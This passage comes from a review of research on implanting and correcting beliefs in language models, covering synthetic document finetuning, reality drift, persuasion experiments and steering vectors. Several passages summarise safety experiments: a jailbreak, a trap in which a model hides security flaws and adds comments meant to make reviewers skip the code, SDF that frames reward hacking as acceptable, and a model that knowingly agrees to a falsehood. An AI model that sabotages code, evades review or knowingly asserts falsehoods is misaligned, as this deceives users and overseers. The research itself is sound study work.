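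Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document diversity by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying how many distinct prompts they generated them from. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Diversity made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved performance on questions about indirect consequences. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a million tokens of paraphrases did almost as well as a million tokens of documents on a test that asks directly which of two accounts is true.

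Some of this improvement may not be propagation, however, because the universe context includes implications and the generator works them out in the documents. A model that gives the right answer about burn safety in bakeries may have been trained on documents about that very topic. To that extent, a diverse set of documents resembles a much longer version of ChainEdit's list of consequences, with the reasons included. It also calls for the same stricter test, in which the operator removes every document that touches on a chosen consequence, trains the model on the rest, and then asks it about that consequence.

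Slocum and colleagues got equally good results when they replaced the documents with synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant, provided that the loss covered the user's words as well as the assistant's. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, produced weaker belief.

### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, and repeated many on models from other developers. They used three kinds of false facts. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Others concerned earlier events, such as a claim that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package, which she had in fact struck down. The rest were egregiously false, and included the hot oven, the inverse cube law and a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend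 on one's location.

They measured belief in four ways:

- a multiple-choice question about details of the false account;
- a multiple-choice question with the true and the false version among the options;
- an open question, with another model judging which version the answer fits;
- an open question that presents both accounts in full and asks the model to reason about which is more likely to be true.

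After SDF, the models usually favoured the false account on the first three tests, even for egregious facts. The fourth test was the hardest, and scores on it fell steadily as the facts became less plausible. In the gravity example, Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but recognised that it was wrong when shown it alongside the correct law.

Other results suggest that the model learned more than a memorised phrase. Telling it that it had just learned something false, and should reason from first principles, lowered its score on the fourth test only slightly. Translating the questions into other languages made little difference, whereas Qin and colleagues' weight edits to a bilingual model seldom carried over from one language to the other. Probes on Haiku and on Llama 3.3 70B also classified many implanted statements as true and many correct ones as false. Belief in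 the egregious facts stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability.

Wang and colleagues also trained Haiku on false instructions for dangerous tasks, such as making methamphetamine, and then jailbroke it with a prompt designed to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false instructions instead of the real ones it had learned in pretraining.

The other was a trap, in which they told Haiku to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users and implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". Haiku sometimes added these comments, which would make its sabotage easier to find. Yet it almost never accepted the claim on the fourth test, so it had only part of the disposition that counts as a belief. Haiku also added the comments when the claim was instead put in the system prompt, the developer's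 standing instructions to the model, so this behavior did not depend on SDF.

Critics expect beliefs implanted in this way to be superficial. They point out that Soviet party members learned what *Pravda* printed and could repeat it on the right occasions without necessarily believing it. Defenders of SDF reply that it never trains the assistant to repeat anything. The documents resemble web pages and contain no conversation, and the assistant's agreement is a generalisation from them. This is a fair answer to the charge of parroting, but it doesn't explain the cases of gravity and the skipped comments, where the answer depended on how someone asked the question.

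*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of this work, treats measurement as the main problem, because a model has many belief-like tendencies and no single test covers them all.

### Do related credences move?

One experiment measured spread more directly, by estimating credences in related claims before and after SDF. It used three of the egregious facts and two small Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experimenter took the average activation on a set of true statements and subtracted the average on a set of false ones to get a direction *w*. The probe's credence in a new statement with activations *a* is then

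P(true) = σ(wᵀa)

where the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each implanted fact had 20 downstream claims, which the fact should make more likely but not certain. For example, if astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The experimenter also tested the negation of each claim and 20 unrelated claims. The table gives the average credences before and after training.

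| Implanted fact | Model | Fact itself | Downstream claims | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics varies with location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
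| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the 8B model, credence in the baking advice rose by 0.38, while credence in its downstream claims fell by 0.02. This matches the architect example, where the school changes but the job does not. In the same model, the change in the mathematics claim did spread, and its downstream claims and their negations all moved in the right direction. The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because the probe already gave it 0.85 before training.

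In the 3B model, scores for the downstream claims rose in all three cases, but scores for the unrelated claims changed too. In the 8B model, the unrelated scores mostly stayed the same. The 3B model therefore had both more propagation and more collateral change, much as weight edits tend to disturb the facts whose keys are closest to the edited fact's key.

The probe's scores are not proper credences, which would add up to 1 for a claim and its negation. For the baking claims in the 3B model, the average scores for the claims and their negations added up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 after, so small differences in the table mean little. The test also covers only 20 claims per fact, and it measures activations without letting the model reason. A larger model could work out a consequence while writing a long answer even if its activations on the bare statement had hardly changed. This may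 partly explain why Slocum and colleagues saw implanted facts affect indirect tasks in a 70-billion-parameter model.

SDF also narrowed the gap between the 8B model's credence in plain truths, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", and in plain falsehoods, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". Before training, its average credence was 0.88 higher for the truths. Afterwards the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted fact. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue did not shrink the gap, which suggests that false content caused the loss. But training on mathematical reasoning cut the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject matter may account for some of the loss.

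*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also found limited spread. It compares SDF with fine-tuning on conversations that express liberal or conservative opinions. Fine-tuning on the conversations shifted the model's answers less as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected a separate task that tests for gender bias. SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour on other tasks.

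This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' results, but the beliefs were of different kinds. An oven's software needs a baking temperature, but a gloomier view of the gig economy does not settle what a model should do in most tasks, so a model that sincerely held that view might behave as before. The result matters more for attempts to change what a model approves of. For example, Jose and Stastny used SDF to present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) as acceptable.

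### Reality drift

Synthetic documents often describe companies, people or products that do not exist. Training on them should make the model treat these as real without changing its other beliefs about what exists. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that the model also begins to treat unrelated invented things as real, which they call reality drift.

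To measure it, they assembled 146 names that the training documents had nothing to do with. About a third were real (Marie Curie, penicillin), a third came from well-known fiction (Sherlock Holmes, Narnia), and a third were their own inventions, such as Orrenhaus Labs. They gave the model an opening like "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

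belief that it is real = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They adjusted this for the length of the endings, then averaged it over seven wordings and several system prompts. The separation is the average for real names minus the average for fictional or made-up ones. Reality drift is how much separation a model loses in training.

Their explanation is that SDF on a finished model interferes with what post-training taught it. The documents would do less harm earlier, between pretraining and post-training, but then a developer would have to repeat the whole of post-training after every change to the documents. Nutter and colleagues propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the adapter on the base model, the version that has had no post-training, and then add the resulting change Δ to the weights of the finished model:

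θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side adds two changes to the base model: what it learned from the documents, and the change that post-training had already made. Adding them this way treats the two changes as independent, which is only approximately true.

They first tried this with documents that give a model one of four hidden habits, such as bringing up animal welfare or promoting itself. The documents attribute the habit to PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company, Nexus Research. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. All rows except the first two are averages over the four habits.

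| | Before SDF | SDF on the finished model | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Belief that the Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Separation of real from made-up names | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Strength of the trained habit, out of 100 | 25 | 61 | 54 |

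These numbers compare only two endings, which together typically had less than 5% of the total probability in most of the seven wordings. The measure ignores most of what the model might say, so it doesn't show how often the model would tell a user that Harry Potter exists. When Nutter and colleagues let the model answer freely and had another model judge the replies, belief in well-known fiction was 30% rather than 53% after ordinary SDF, and 8% rather than 29% with grafting. Belief in made-up names after ordinary SDF hardly changed, at 58%. The drift is therefore real, but the first measure exaggerates it for famous characters.

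In at least one experiment, which used five false facts, grafting's advantage over ordinary SDF did not come from a weaker belief. Nutter and colleagues compared the graft with an earlier stage of ordinary SDF that had reached about the same strength of belief. The graft kept a separation of 81 points, against 60 for ordinary SDF, and scored 78 against 66 on general ability. Matching the strength of belief matters because a graft can teach less. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the trained habit scored 43 out of 100 with a graft and 75 without one.

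The best evidence for the view that beliefs should enter a model the way its first ones did comes from a test of the full procedure. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal-welfare documents mixed with web text, then post-trained it themselves. The resulting model believed in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 as firmly as the other models did, at about 95%, but its belief in made-up names was only 5 points higher than that of a control model that had never seen the documents. Grafting did much worse, avoiding only a third of the drift that ordinary SDF caused. The habit was also weakest after the full procedure, at 46 out of 100, compared with 66 after ordinary SDF and 72 after grafting. However, their post-training used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so it is uncertain how much of the belief or the habit would survive commercial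 post-training.

### What the document tag costs

The document tag reduces reality drift without changing the order of training. When Nutter and colleagues added it to ordinary SDF on Qwen3-14B, belief in fictional things fell from 52% to 26%, and belief in made-up ones fell from 59% to 28%. With grafting, the two figures fell to 16% and 10%. But the trained habit also weakened, by about 13 points with ordinary SDF and 10 with grafting.

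Both effects plausibly have the same cause. A model trained on untagged documents can learn to predict them only by changing its predictions about text in general. If the documents are tagged, the model can learn, in part, that certain claims hold in text that follows the tag, and leave its other predictions unchanged. This keeps Nexus Research out of unrelated conversations, but when the tag is absent, the model is also less likely to use what it learned.

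Slocum and colleagues found a smaller drawback. In their tests, the tag and the web text reduced unwanted mentions of the implanted fact, though not quite to the original level, and did not weaken the belief much. They left the tag out of the loss, because including it reduced belief, particularly on questions about indirect consequences. The two groups may disagree because they measured different things. A question about cakes already brings up baking, so the model can recall the temperature without the tag. But a habit such as raising animal welfare has to appear when nobody has mentioned the subject, and a belief tied to the tag is less useful there.

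## The view that models should be corrected by argument

SDF has to put the consequences of a correction into the weights before anyone asks about them, whereas a model corrected in the prompt can work them out when it is asked. If a user writes that Messi has joined Inter Miami, the weights still encode his old club, but the model can read the sentence as it answers a question about his league or home city and infer the answer from it.

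A prompt can also contain more than a triplet. In the architect example, an operator could supply the rates for both schools along with the correction and let the model calculate the new probability. The weights don't change, so the correction does no lasting damage to other facts, though it is also lost when the conversation ends. A weight edit takes effect even if the new claim is false, whereas a model that evaluates arguments could reject a bad correction.

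The case for correcting models by argument depends on how they respond to arguments. A model that accepts bad arguments as readily as good ones offers no protection against false corrections. If a model concedes the disputed point but changes nothing else, the correction has mostly failed.

### How in-context editing works

The simplest form of the idea is in-context editing, the "Imagine that" prompt that Cohen and colleagues used to beat ROME on RippleEdits. The order in which a model computes helps explain why it works. Suppose a new fact makes the actor Ellie Kemper a citizen of Croatia, and someone asks for the head of state of her country. To answer immediately, the model has to find the country in one layer and look up its head of state in a later one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fact edited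 with ROME can appear in too late a layer for the model to use it in the second step. Adding redundant edits nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, but somewhat reduced specificity and the naturalness of the model's language.

A model can use a sentence in the prompt from its first layer onward. If it also writes "Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia" before it answers, that step becomes part of the text too, and the model can use all its layers for the next step.

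Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, built an editing method on this. They put five worked examples before the question. Each example has a new fact, a question, a chain of steps and an answer. In the Kemper example, the chain goes from her citizenship to Croatia, then to its head of state, Zoran Milanović. The method can choose examples whose questions are closest in meaning to the one being asked. When there are thousands of corrections, it stores them outside the model and retrieves one at a time, stopping when the model detects no contradiction between the retrieved facts and its answer.

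The RippleCoT paper tested the method on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps. On the part with invented facts, the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna answered 87.3% correctly with the worked examples, 20.6% with "Imagine that" alone and 12.2% after a ROME edit. These scores overstate how well the method works, because the worked examples came from MQuAKE and a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its three phrasings correctly. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, RippleCoT scored 47.5%, slightly below ROME at 48.4% and MEMIT at 50.2%. Reasoning models now write out such steps without examples, so RippleCoT is mainly of historical interest.

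A more basic limit is that these results don't show whether models accept the claims they reason from. "Imagine that" introduces a claim as a supposition, and a model can reason from a supposition without accepting it, much as a reader can work out what a character in a novel should do next. In-context editing shows that models can derive consequences from a claim in the prompt, but we need experiments on persuasion to test whether they will accept the claim when their weights would otherwise lead them to another answer and nobody has told them to pretend.

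### Evidence and pressure

A message is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. In Bayesian terms,

odds after = odds before × P(message | claim true) / P(message | claim false)

A link to Inter Miami's announcement would greatly raise the odds that the user's claim is true. The claim alone is weaker evidence, but it still counts, because people are often right about football. A stubborn user who is wrong would repeat the claim about as often as one who is right, so the tenth repetition adds almost no evidence, and a model that gives in at that point is responding to pressure.

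Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested nine models with a procedure called DuET-PD. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. When a model answered correctly, they argued for a plausible wrong answer over three turns, and when it answered wrongly, they argued for the right one. Every message claimed that the answer it argued for was correct. Six of the seven versions added an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authorities, or positive or negative emotion, while the seventh just repeated the claim. After each turn they asked the question again, but kept this check out of the conversation history.

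The table shows the results after three turns, averaged over the seven versions.

| Model | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 64% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Average of nine models | 93% | 79% | 54% | 52% |

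Misleading persuasion lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions from 55.85% to 27.32%. The second figure is a share of all the questions, although Tan and colleagues describe it in their text as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct stance. GPT-4o kept about 49% of the answers it originally had right.

GPT-4o accepted true corrections more often than false ones, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything on the knowledge questions. On safety, five of the seven open models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Even GPT-4o's result may have little to do with the quality of the arguments. A model is probably less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so it would give those up more easily whatever the argument.

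The seven versions allow a better test. In the two GPT-4o models, averaged over both sets of questions, bare repetition corrected 78% of wrong answers and overturned 32% of right ones. Appeals to evidence corrected 86% and overturned 41%, so the added argument helped true and false claims about equally. In the open models, appeals to evidence were slightly less persuasive than repetition for both kinds of claim.

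The models could not look up an invented statistic, and a careful person might also believe a false claim that came with convincing figures. That does not justify their being swayed by repetition, which alone produced most of the effect. The models' inability to check evidence also counts against correction by argument, because someone with a false claim can supply the same kind of argument as someone with a true one.

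Tan and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to balance resisting false claims with accepting valid corrections, using pairs of better and worse replies. When they rewarded only resistance, the model gave up fewer than 1% of its right answers on safety, but it also accepted only 1% of valid corrections. When they rewarded both, it gave up 14% of its right answers and accepted 70% of valid corrections. On the knowledge questions, however, the balanced version still gave up 74% of its right answers. A system prompt urging caution lowered the share on those questions only from 97% to 95%.

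Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, varied who made a false claim, how they put it, and how the system prompt described the model. They used yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, and repeated each question after every turn of persuasion. Some models changed their answers almost immediately; in Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of the changes came at the first turn. GPT-4o-mini resisted 84% of the attempts on general knowledge, but only 43% on medicine.

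Some changes to the prompt affected how easily the models gave way, even though they had no bearing on the question. When the system prompt described GPT-4o-mini as having low self-esteem, its resistance on general knowledge fell from 84% to 64.5%. Attributing the claim to an authority made Llama 3.3-70B give way more often on the same questions and Mistral 7B less often. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give way sooner.

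Huang, Kwak and An found that fine-tuning on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 98.6%, while Llama models stayed below 14%. They tested only false claims, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini may have learned to resist valid corrections too, like the version of Llama that Tan and colleagues trained only to resist.

### Do stronger models hold out?

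Newer models do better in short exchanges than in long ones. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who is sure of a false claim and offers a new one-sentence argument each turn, adapted to the tested model's last reply. They used 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, and counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim unconditionally and in its own voice.

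| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Right position still in the reasoning at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | reasoning not available |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 83% |

The collapse rates include the 2% to 8% of questions that the models got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score.

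The last column comes from the text that some models write before they reply. In one conversation, the user insisted that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it maintained this until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. In its reasoning on that turn, it wrote that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

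A model like this has changed its answer but not its reasoning, so it has not fully taken on the belief. This makes the false claim less worrying, since the model may recover the truth later. But it is a problem for anyone using the same method to correct a real error, because the model may agree with the correction without reasoning from it.

The simulated user's tone also seems to have mattered more than its arguments. Replies weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments and 22% for plain disagreement. Tan and colleagues had found emotional appeals the least effective. This may be because Tang and colleagues scored the reply to the user, which a model might soften for someone who sounds upset, while Tan and colleagues repeated a multiple-choice question outside the conversation. The simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so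 the percentages don't measure each tactic's effect.

Researchers at Meta found that models used as judges were similarly insensitive to truth. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), they asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide whether texts were harmful, toxic or machine-written, then challenged each verdict, right or wrong. When the challenges were scripted, between 56% and 63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the right answer. The figure was 70% when another model made the challenges and adapted its arguments over ten turns.

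If a judge starts out right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and then changes verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be for the worse. The scripted results are therefore roughly what we would expect if the truth had little influence on which verdicts changed. The researchers selected borderline cases and ran the OpenAI and Claude models without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to clear facts or to models run with it.

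Even a challenge with no content can change an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such a challenge changed 46% of answers across ten models. A model can also keep its answer without good grounds. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports that in medical models that read images, the stability of a verdict is independent of whether it is based on the image. So neither changing an answer nor keeping it shows, on its own, that a model has weighed the evidence.

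### When a user withdraws a reason

Persuasion experiments usually add claims, but a user can also withdraw one by saying that an earlier premise was a mistake, without claiming that the opposite is true. In AGM terms, the model should contract by that premise and check which conclusions the remaining premises still support.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, candidate A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The model should now go by the scores, and the answer is still B. If A had scored 10, the answer would have changed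 to A.

In general, if *E₀* is the original evidence and *R* is the part the user withdraws, the model should answer from

E₁ = E₀ without R

and its earlier answer should make no difference. The table gives the average accuracy on this task and three others, when the models answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason.

| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | Answer should stand: direct | Answer should stand: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
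|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI (tracking changing situations) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On the priority task, every model answered correctly at first and needed only to compare three numbers, yet more than half of the direct answers were wrong when the original answer was still correct. The 93.1% accuracy where a change was due is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always dropped its old answer would also do well there. Some of the written reasoning shows how models came to drop a correct answer. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, some models excluded that candidate and compared only the other two scores, treating the loss of one reason for choosing the candidate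 as a reason against choosing them.

Brief reasoning helped a great deal, which supports the idea that models can work out consequences when they are allowed to reason. Reminders to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising direct accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across five of the models when the answer should not have changed. Fine-tuning on a task substantially improved accuracy on that task, but gains on other tasks were modest and uneven.

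Some small models make the opposite mistake and keep answers they should change. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) took logic problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter and changed one premise after the model had answered. The change could add support for the conclusion, add a fact that defeats it, remove its support, or add something irrelevant. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the change added support, and wrong every time it removed support or added a defeating fact. When a correct first answer should have changed, both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B kept it 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini, which is similar in size to Qwen3-4B, did so only 20% of the time, but it also changed 10% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

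Dhanda used only 20 or 30 problems per model, so the 60% may rest on a few cases. The two experiments also presented the change differently. Park and colleagues told the models to withdraw a statement, which may have suggested that the answer had to change too. Dhanda showed the models the revised premises and asked again. If that explains the different results, small models' answers depend partly on how the prompt presents a change, not only on what the remaining premises support. Neither experiment included the large models that Tang and colleagues tested, which might revise more reliably.

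### What else changes when a model is persuaded

Most persuasion experiments only retest the disputed claim, though a few of those described here also test related answers or later actions. An obvious next step, which none of them takes, would be to persuade a model with an argument, ask it the kind of questions in RippleEdits, and compare the results with those of a model told to imagine the same fact.

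The most direct test is in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer an unsafe request. Before and after the ten rounds, Geng and colleagues asked the second model for its view and gave it a task in which its choice of tool implied a view. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

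When the persuader relied on relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated view in only 27.2% of cases, but its behaviour in 37.8%. The abstract calls the two kinds of change aligned, but the paper later calls them partly misaligned, which fits these numbers better. Because the figures are totals, we can't work out from them how often a model that changed its view on a question also changed its behaviour on that question.

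The persuasion technique affected what the models said but had no detectable effect on what they did. Across five techniques, GPT-5 changed its stated views 61% to 73% of the time and its behaviour 40% to 44% of the time. Stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If actions followed from the conclusions of an argument, we would expect stated views and behaviour to change together more closely.

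Long texts can have a similar effect even when no one is trying to persuade the model. After reading political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of survey questions and its behaviour on 23.3%. Geng and colleagues tested whether the relevant passages were responsible by hiding the sentences closest in meaning to each question. This had no consistent effect on the size of the change in either of the two models they tried. The general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than its arguments about each question, so this too looks unlike revising a belief because of evidence.

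Related answers can even move in opposite directions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes how a Llama model responded to five turns of increasingly sceptical messages about climate change. On average, the model stated its position about as firmly at the end as at the start, but it had become less firm about the facts of climate change and firmer in rebutting myths about it. A model that had come to doubt the science should have become less firm on both.

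In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading AI agents affects their work on unrelated tasks. They persuaded agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, to change sides on a controversial topic, then had them write code or research another subject on the web. Any effect would be collateral change, since a new opinion on online privacy should not alter how an agent looks up diabetes treatments.

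Agents that had read persuasive messages spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than agents that had a neutral conversation of the same length. But agents with no earlier conversation behaved more like the agents that had read persuasive messages, so the neutral conversation may have caused the difference. The effect was about the same whether or not the agent had changed its mind, and agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger effects. This suggests that the conversation affected the later work through something other than the new belief.

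In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues skipped the persuasion and stated, just before the task, that the agent believed or disbelieved the claim. Agents assigned the belief averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those assigned disbelief. Stating a belief without arguing for it can therefore change what an agent does, even on an unrelated task.

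## The view that steering and context shift the same odds

A developer can also change a model's answers without stating or arguing for anything, by adding a steering vector to its activations. Like a prompt, the vector has no lasting effect. Bigelow and colleagues argue that prompts and steering vectors both change the odds a model assigns to a concept, and that their effects add on a logarithmic scale. If so, an operator could correct a belief with a vector, a prompt or both. Whether related beliefs would also change is a separate question.

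### How steering works

Steering replaces an activation *v* with *v + m·d*, where *m* is a multiplier and *d* is the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text. To find *d* for a concept *c*, such as a psychopathic persona, Bigelow and colleagues used questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each followed by "Yes" or "No". The answers fit the persona in only one of the two sets. They recorded the activations at the last token in one layer.

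Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text, so *d* should mainly represent the concept. Steering pushes the model towards the persona when *m* is positive and away from it when *m* is negative. It usually had a clear effect in only one or a few layers.

### Why the two effects should add

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

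log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

Bigelow and colleagues treat context as the evidence and steering as a change to the odds before it, the prior.

Their context consists of *N* examples in which an assistant answers as the persona would. If every example counted equally, the log odds would rise in proportion to *N*. But earlier work found that each further example helps a language model less than the one before, following a power law. Suppose that the *n*th example adds A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The first *N* examples then add up to approximately

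A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

If α is 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples give only twice as much evidence.

The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis. This holds that a model encodes each concept as a direction, that an activation is a sum of such directions in different amounts, and that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. In that case, the log odds of *c* rise in a straight line with the amount of *d* in the activation. Adding *m·d* therefore raises them by a fixed amount, *a·m*, whatever the model is reading. Bigelow and colleagues call this a change in the prior because it does not depend on the input. The full equation is

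log odds of *c* = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where *b* is the log odds with no steering and no examples. Log odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose that *b* is −4, that steering is worth +2, and that the examples are worth +3.

| Intervention | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |
| Steering only | −2 | 0.12 |
| Examples only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | +1 | 0.73 |

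On their own, steering and the examples raise the probability by about 10 and 25 points. Together they raise it by 71, because the curve that converts log odds to probabilities is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest at 0.5. The account therefore predicts sudden shifts, in which a model hardly responds to the first examples and then changes over the next few. It reaches a probability of 0.5 when the number of examples is

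N\* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If α and γ are both 0.5, it takes 36 examples to add the +3 shown in the table. The model needs 64 examples to reach a probability of 0.5 without steering, but only 16 with it.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They chose personas that the model rarely adopts by default but can learn from 128 examples or fewer. Each persona came with 1,000 statements, and someone with that persona would agree with only half of them, so steering could not succeed just by making "Yes" more likely.

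They fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α to the model's average answers, then predicted its answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and actual answers had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science.

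These correlations are good evidence that the two effects add, though they somewhat overstate how well the equation fits. Averaging over many questions removes most of the noise, and when probabilities run from near 0 to near 1, any curve of roughly the right shape will correlate well with them. The correlations are weaker evidence that steering and context change beliefs, because the same equation would fit if steering only pushed the final answer by a fixed amount, without changing anything that other answers depend on.

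The equation also holds only for moderate steering. When *m* is too large, the model's answers drift towards chance, even after a long run of examples that all point the same way. In at least one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

A steered model and a prompted model can give the same odds while having different internal states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered run. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost never moves them to another such point. Even if someone designs a vector to reach one, the steered and prompted runs diverge at the next token.

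The odds account doesn't require an exact match, since two different states can yield the same probability. But Mishra and colleagues also looked for approximate matches in three models, for instance by putting many examples before the prompt, and the activations remained far apart. A steering vector and a prompt that make the target belief equally likely could therefore have different effects on everything else.

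### From a changed prior to its consequences

For an ideal reasoner, changing the prior on a claim also changes the probability of whatever depends on it. In the architect example, the credence in school B rises from 0.02 to 0.95, a shift of about 6.8 in log odds. If a vector produced that shift in the model's belief, its credence in "architect" should fall from 0.69 to 0.13 without further intervention. The equation contains only the odds of the concept being steered, so even a perfect fit would not show whether the credence in "architect" falls as it should.

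Testing personas makes the gap hard to see. A persona is a broad tendency, and Bigelow and colleagues' questions all sample it directly. A vector that changes hundreds of answers about manipulation and remorse has generalized widely, but none of those answers follows from another in the way that Messi's league follows from his club. They also tested a task in which the model learns to swap the labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences, but this has no factual consequences either.

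Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a task that does allow an exact check on related beliefs. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the curve, which showed the mean and spread it had inferred. Sarfati and colleagues then moved activations from lists with a mean of 300 halfway towards those from lists with a mean of 700. The predicted mean rose to 500, as intended, but the predicted spread also widened, even though both sets of lists had a spread of 100.

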